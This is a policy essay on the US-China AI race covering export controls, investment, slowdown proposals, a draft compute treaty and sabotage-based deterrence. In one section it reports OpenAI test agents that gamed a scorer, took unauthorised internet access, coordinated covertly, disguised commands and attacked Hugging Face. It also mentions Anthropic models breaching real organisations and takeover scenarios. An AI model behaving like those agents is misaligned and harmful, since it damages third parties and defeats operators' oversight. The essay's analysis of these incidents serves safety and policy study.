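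The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the main chip export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into tiers, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguished three aims that Trump's chip policy could pursue: denying chips to rivals, selling as much American technology as possible, or using chips as leverage in wider negotiations. These aims conflict, because chips provide leverage only while their sale is still negotiable. By November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier of chips.

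Chinese companies could also avoid the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel pointed to Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of Malaysia's new capacity was for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and other Chinese companies.

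Under a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, and that a company can't avoid it by hiring someone else to train its model. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the data centre changes its customers. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand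 and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 such chips, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections. 750 of those chips would take about five months to do the same. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3 on compute rented without a licence, but a frontier model of 2026 would need far more compute.

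BIS will also consider licence applications above the limit case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it that authority.

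Controls may also encourage China to make its own chips. Trump raised this objection on 20 November. He wanted to sell China only "older chips" and said he would accept selling none, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him adding that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent said the same day that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent has taken a harder line than Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, who has favoured sales.

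If Bessent is right about the orders, China is developing its own chips even when it can buy American ones, and selling it more would probably not stop it. The low orders don't show whether earlier controls started or accelerated that effort. Controls will have limited China's programme when it mattered most if very powerful AI arrives while Chinese chips are still years behind. But if Chinese chips catch up first, the United States will have lost both its Chinese customers and its leverage.

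The administration has also promoted American chips and models abroad, partly as another means of control. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said the aim was for American models to run on American hardware all over the world. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* explains that officials expected this to preserve American leverage over increasingly powerful AI, since the United States would control the chips and models that other countries used. But wider sales also create more ways for the technology to reach China. WorldECR's *Trump’s AI action plan signals shift ‘from guardrails to greenlights’* (2025) reports the view of Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics that the administration was spreading American technology even at the risk of some capabilities reaching China.

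### Investment and the pace of the race

Investment is the other way to widen the gap. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at every intellectual task. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project in defence procurement. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies more on private companies. CEPA counts 90 recommendations in the plan, including faster approval for data centres, fewer environmental rules, action against restrictive state laws and more AI exports. The plan also recommends research on how to understand and control AI systems, so it does not treat all safety work as an obstacle to winning the race.

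More investment lowers the danger from China only if it speeds up the United States more than it speeds up China. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of capability in 2032 and China, by following it, in 2033. If investment brings the American date forward to 2030 and China still follows a year later, the lead is still one year, but safety researchers everywhere have two fewer years to work. This outcome is plausible when the follower learns mainly from the leader, as it does at first in Gan's scenario.

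Aschenbrenner answered that if American laboratories kept their discoveries secret, faster work would widen their lead instead of helping China keep up. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but Germany had abandoned its crash effort by 1942, and Soviet spies obtained enough of the American design for Moscow to test a copy in 1949. Modern laboratories might keep their secrets better, but they would have to do so while selling access to their models. A further objection is that racing defeats itself even if the secrets are kept, because of how Beijing would react to the prospect of losing.

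### Military adoption

The Action Plan also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster, which could help deter a rival's military from attacking. If American forces can detect an attack sooner and keep their networks running, Beijing has less to gain from starting one. Deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does nothing about an AI system that has escaped its operators.

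Military adoption of AI can also bring back the danger that the lead is meant to reduce. Hegseth's memo on imperfect alignment shows how easily a military in a hurry accepts less testing. If American decision-support software is faster than China's but gives more false alarms, both countries are in more danger in a crisis. Bessent thinks some limits are possible without giving up the lead. He said an agreement to keep a human involved in any major military operation had "nothing to do with competition". Such a limit would not slow the training of models, although it could slow a military in battle.

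## The case that the leader's own programme is the larger danger

If the United States is ahead in AI, the first system capable of escaping its operators will probably be American, because escape takes abilities that only the most advanced systems have. The leading country has to control those abilities before anyone has had practice doing so, while a follower can learn from the leader's accidents. Some people conclude that Americans have more to fear from their own laboratories than from China's.

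A large lead makes this worry stronger. In the race formula, suppose the American programme has an 80% chance of arriving first and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does, while the Chinese programme has a 40% risk. The American programme contributes 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points, to the total risk. The Chinese programme contributes 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points. The American share is larger as long as:

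r / d < q / (1 − q)

If q is 0.8, the Chinese programme would have to be more than four times as dangerous as the American one to be the larger source of risk. The figures are illustrative, and they aren't enough to decide whether to slow down, because slowing down also lowers q. But anyone confident of a large American lead has reason to worry about American accidents.

Washington can also do something about those accidents. Congress can pass a law that binds OpenAI and send inspectors to its offices, but it has no such power over a laboratory in Beijing.

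People who hold this view regard "China will do it anyway" as an excuse. The argument has some force against safety work that would slow a country down in a race, but other safety work lowers the total risk whatever China does. A Chinese official could use the same excuse about America, and if each government waits for the other, neither programme gets safer. They also argue that a country is responsible first for the harm its own laboratories do, and only then for harm it failed to prevent abroad.

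### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence for this position is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Most of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

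OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, later studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained limited internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

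OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack on Hugging Face, but METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It did not, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

This is the same kind of misalignment as in the coin experiment, but in a system able to break into another company. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs and that training had then reinforced it. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but continued anyway.

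The incident was still a long way from a lasting loss of control. OpenAI shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing. In more than 7% of the records, agents had made one command look like another, but these were small, easily noticed trials. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were instead trying to fool an automated scorer. A more capable model with the same habits would be more dangerous. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he gives no calculation for this.

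OpenAI had chances to stop the agents earlier, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and OpenAI records that those on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until four days later.

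OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but was not using it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A regulator could have required the monitoring, which supports the claim that domestic policy can address such failures. In later tests, the model's tendency to tamper with infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT customers. A law that covered only products on sale would therefore not have applied to the test, where the danger arose.

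Most of what the public knows about the safeguards comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and METR discloses that OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not assess the safeguards or the company's response. They had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material.

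### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic has had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of them published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. In the breach of Australia's Medicare data portal, the danger came from the American programme, which to Australia is a foreign one.

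These cases show that American laboratories can lose control of their agents for days, but not that Chinese laboratories do so less often. Hugging Face and Australia had reason to announce what had happened to them, and the American companies then published at least part of what happened. A Chinese laboratory whose agents damaged only its own network might tell nobody. The comparison between the two countries therefore depends mainly on the argument that the most capable systems appear first in the leading country. The incidents are evidence that such systems can already misbehave on a large scale.

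### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner proposed that a leader slow down at the most dangerous stage for as long as it can without being overtaken. Researchers call this "spending the lead". For example, a company nine months ahead might work at full speed until its systems can do most AI research, then spend eight months finding out whether they are safe to use for that research.

In "Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk" (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated how the risk of an AI takeover varies with the time available.

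| Situation | Time for safety work | Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| A strong international agreement | around 10 years | about 7% |
| The US government makes a longer lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years | about 13% |
| The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | about 20% |
| The leading company is mostly unwilling to, but a few of its staff work on the problem | very little | about 45% |

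The largest drop, from 45% to 20%, comes when a company becomes willing to use up a lead of a few months. If that is right, even a short lead is worth having and using up. But the estimates are one researcher's judgements. The situations also differ in how seriously the people in charge take the danger, as well as in how much time they have, so the extra months can't account for the whole drop.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, shows how hard it could be to use such a short lead for safety work. Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's model, which narrows the gap, and by autumn 2027 China is about two months behind. Researchers then find signs that the company's newest system is working against them. In one ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually kills nearly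 everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its system more safely, and the government helps it stay ahead by giving it computing power taken from other American companies. The scenario isn't evidence about what will happen, but it shows that a developer planning to use a nine-month lead for safety work can have only two months left after one theft.

Sceptics reply that a lead of months is too short for the alignment work. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Even Trump puts the US lead over China at only a year, though in Gan's scenario a leader could pause for longer than its lead.

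Some safety work can be done in a few months or weeks, though. Turning on an existing monitor takes much less time than discovering how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI, a leading company, did give up some time for safety, but only after its agents' attack in July. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security, which it says significantly set back its research. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

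### Proposals to slow the laboratories together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the competition between laboratories to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The letter asked for an international effort, supported by the US government, to develop tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). According to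 Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They did not demand an immediate slowdown, despite CNN's headline. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei went further in September and called for a slower pace now. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Two things changed his mind about pace. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of agents might do. Amodei does not ask companies to stop training models. He proposes three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

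1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
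3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Evaluators of this kind might have questioned the decision in June to let the ExploitGym test continue. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and Amodei had already asked for something stronger in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models.

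The second step would ease the problem of American competitors being only weeks apart, because they could all slow down together and use the country's lead over China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the best rule might be a limit on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors to judge the risk. It acknowledges that such a rule would take longer to prepare and be hard to implement competently. If China doesn't slow down, the limit could backfire, as the monthly ceiling did in Gan's two-country scenario.

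For this reason, Amodei wants to slow American laboratories and hinder Chinese ones at the same time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions: limits on the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. According to Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, he told CBS News that a Chinese refusal to slow down would be the "toughest dilemma" for his plan.

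Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would help China, and he sides with Trump. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the United States to lose its lead by slowing down. Both could be right about different slowdowns. A two-month pause does little harm to a one-year lead, but it may use up most of a three-month lead, and a rival that steals a model during the pause gains more than two months of progress.

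Amodei's commercial interest is another reason for caution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leading company has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone equally, so limits would be more credible if a government set them.

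### Whether talk of a race creates one

"The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, argues that the United States and China are not in an established race to a decisive form of AI, and that American companies and officials are helping to start one by insisting that it is under way. This challenges a premise behind much of the case for hurrying. An American president announces that whoever wins AI wins, and his government loosens rules at home and restricts chip exports. Officials in Beijing reasonably infer that Washington is seeking permanent dominance, so they put more state money into frontier models. Americans then cite that spending as proof that China was already racing.

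If so, talking less about victory would be a form of safety work that requires little effort. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share the worry. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what the winner would gain. He thinks Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a slight advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He still accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

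Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the talk, so its effect is hard to test. China's leaders can also see American export controls and data centres, and might respond to those even if every American speech were conciliatory. Amodei ran into this problem when his essay urged American companies to slow down but also called for tighter chip controls. Chen reports that the state-backed *Global Times* dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Softer language would do the most good if Beijing has not yet decided to race, but may come too late if it has already decided to for reasons of its own.

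## The case for holding back both programmes, by treaty or by threat

Some people reject the choice between beating China and slowing down at home, because they think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, it matters little which country builds one first. The chance of arriving first cancels out of the race formula when the two programmes are equally dangerous. Domestic safety work can't solve the problem either while the rival carries on. Suppose each programme has an independent 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. Halving the American risk lowers the total only from 99% to 94.5%. These figures are illustrative, but people who believe something like them want to hold back both programmes.

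The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, takes the bleakest view of the risk. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The case for restraint does not require so much pessimism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's governance team, argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

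Supporters of joint restraint have proposed two ways to achieve it. The United States and China could sign a treaty that limits AI training, or each could threaten to sabotage the other's projects if they go too far.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument the assumptions behind an American Manhattan Project for AI, namely that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race likely to end in war, loss of control or the abuse of power.

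The first danger they describe is war. A superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage over China only if it could stop China from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government that understood this would see the American project as a threat to its survival and would have a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories involved before the Americans finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited.

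Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard with such large data centres. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the two countries would be so close that neither could spare time for safety. Better security might stop Chinese spies from stealing the American model and erasing the lead, but that would give Beijing more reason to attack.

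A project that escaped attack could still lose control of its system, and a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would then endanger its own country. Such a system would also be harder to control, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, and a control method that works on one system may fail on a far more capable one that arrives soon afterwards.

Even if the AI can be controlled, a few people in a company or a security agency would command a system more powerful than any army, including their own country's. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. A race against China meant to protect democracy might therefore end democracy in the United States, even if the United States won.

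The step from race to war is the least certain. Beijing might prefer the risk of an American superintelligence to attacking American soil, since an attack could start the nuclear war it wants to avoid. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly attacked the leader, but players in a game don't risk their own cities. And if Fearon is right that countermeasures would protect a country's nuclear weapons, the advantage isn't decisive and neither side needs to race or attack.

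### Whether each side would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race between the two countries is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs like these, where a higher number is better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
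| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose the United States believes with probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if:

10p > p + 1, so p > 1/9, or about 11%

With these payoffs, even poor inspections would give each side enough confidence to hold back. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less certain each side needs to be that the other is holding back.

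The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If we call that payoff w, the break-even probability is 1/(11 − w). When w is 9, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that China is doing the same. When w is above 10, racing is better whatever China does, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The table can't show which value of w is right, because w is an assumption. Someone who thinks a safe American victory is likely and very valuable will choose a high w, while someone who expects war, escape or a coup will choose a low one.

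The table also does not support restraint by one country alone. If China races regardless, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers equally disastrous. If that government cares only about national survival, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse its decision.

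### If the advantage comes gradually

AI might strengthen a country gradually, as electricity did, by improving its factories, software and weapons a little each year. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would then be unlikely, because rivals could copy the technology and keep up. If one country began to pull ahead, the others would notice in time to steal its discoveries or attack.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker in this case, but so is the argument for racing. If second place costs a country some income and influence but not its independence, Beijing has little reason to bomb a data centre. Researchers also have more time to adapt their control methods from one model to the next. A lead might still be worth having, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to the United States seeking a general technological advantage. People who want a lead only for safety work and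 better cyber defence can therefore agree with most of what they say.

Some of the danger remains, though. An AI system can escape its operators without being able to defeat an army, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did a lot without that ability. Fear of a decisive advantage can also start a war, even if no one would ever have gained that advantage.

A gradual advantage may also make joint restraint easier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a following state that each choose to pause or race, and assumes that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, the less the winner gains over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for both states to prefer to pause.

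The model has four possible outcomes. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause without needing an agreement. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, in some conditions both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause expect China to do.

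The outcome depends on how bad the two governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is strengthening and point to open letters and opinion polls, but these are weak evidence of what governments believe. In one poll they cite, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but Trump remains unpersuaded.

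### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that development could proceed safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI, Prince Harry, and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the number of signatories later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

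The statement is impressively broad, but it doesn't explain how to make China comply. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, as saying that a US-only moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Scher and colleagues agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another developer reached the same point. They therefore drafted a 15-article treaty that the two countries would lead and others would join.

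The draft limits the compute used for training. Limits on what models can do were the first choice, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Compute used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
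| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

These strict limits would have banned training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the threshold. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute only if they know where the chips are. The draft treaty requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a registered and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them if necessary, and would update the register at least every 90 days. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. The roughly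 750 H100s that a Chinese company can now use abroad without an American licence would reach that level in about 16 days. Although both are based on numbers of chips, American export controls and the treaty therefore have very different aims.

A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use less than 10²² FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and would not have to tell anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restriction also makes the treaty harder to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the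 banned research in secret.

Other proposals would let some development continue above the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes plans for a joint international laboratory. Only that laboratory could build models above 10²³ FLOP in one plan, or above 10²⁴ in another. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, proposed a moratorium based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A joint laboratory would let research continue without letting either country win, but both governments would have to trust its staff and security. It would be just as dangerous as a national laboratory if it could not control what it built.

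The MIRI draft could halt development for decades. That would give alignment researchers more time, but safety research would remain essential, because one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that those researchers have a record of success over many years.

### Military projects and violations

The draft applies the same training limits to armies as to companies, but it allows lighter checks at sites sensitive for national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise resist, and recognise that other members might find the difference unfair. The lighter checks are a serious weakness if the danger is a rival's military programme, because a state could cheat at one of these sites.

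The treaty would also do little about ordinary military AI. A targeting program trained with less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval. American and Chinese ships near Taiwan could therefore still rely on software that misclassifies a precaution as an attack.

A government that suspects a secret project can ask for an inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council needs a consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories or action against its own violations.

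Enforcement against the two most important members would therefore depend on what each was prepared to do to the other. The draft recommends starting with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or in an emergency, a member with credible evidence may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The council reviews the action, but the member need not wait for its permission. Members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other members may still attack it if it then tries to build superintelligence.

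Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need such strong enforcement, because no rational government would want to restart a race that threatened its own survival. Scher and colleagues allow for governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them, which seems wise when the leader of one of the two main signatories plays down the risk. But it is hard to believe that Washington or Beijing would accept a missile strike on its own territory because of a promise it had made years earlier.

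Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of very large training runs, and building up to the full treaty. The two governments have since agreed only to measures far more modest than that treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of restraint that would not need a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore be ready to sabotage the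 project, and a government that knew this would have less reason to attempt it.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford summarises the fear behind it, which is that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to make even more powerful AI and improve its cyber weapons and defences until nobody could catch up.

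Ordinary progress in AI is not supposed to trigger sabotage. The trigger is a project that another state sees as an imminent threat to its survival, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain. One likely warning sign is AI that carries out AI research without people, because each system might then quickly produce a better one. The threatened state could respond in increasingly serious ways:

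1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model works badly.
3. It attacks openly through computer networks, perhaps by disabling a data centre's power or cooling.
4. It attacks the data centres physically.

The threat applies to American projects as much as to Chinese ones. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, warns that rivals would not stand idly by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. A large American lead would therefore make sabotage more likely, which complicates any plan to use that lead to impose terms on China.

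A state that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it is attacked, but one that threatens sabotage must act before its rival finishes, so it has to judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is. Each government needs to know roughly what the other's laboratories can do, where its main data centres are and what it will not accept. Each must also believe that sabotage would work.

To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond to a threatening project and allow outsiders some view of their data centres. They also suggest putting the largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

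### Objections to the threat

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, was an early assessment of the plan. According to Longterm Wiki, critics at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have objected that the plan's red lines are unclear, that states can't easily observe each other's progress, that sabotage could escalate and that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading.

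A red line against AI that does AI research would be hard to draw. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues say this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If Beijing objected to any use of AI in AI research, American companies would already have crossed the line, but if it objected only to research done without people, outsiders might not notice when that began. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer in TIME that the United States must make clear which rival projects it will not accept. A public warning would help, but somebody would still have to define a "destabilizing" project in terms that both governments can recognise.

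AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan acknowledges. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An important improvement in training methods may leave no trace outside the laboratory. A state might also spread its work across several sites, so that an attack on one would destroy only part of the project. Greater openness about data centres would help only with the sites a state admits to having.

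*Against racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and deterrence would be dangerously unstable. Tighter security at American laboratories is one of the most useful kinds of domestic safety work because it would make theft less likely, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to see what those laboratories are doing, or to stop them without bombing them.

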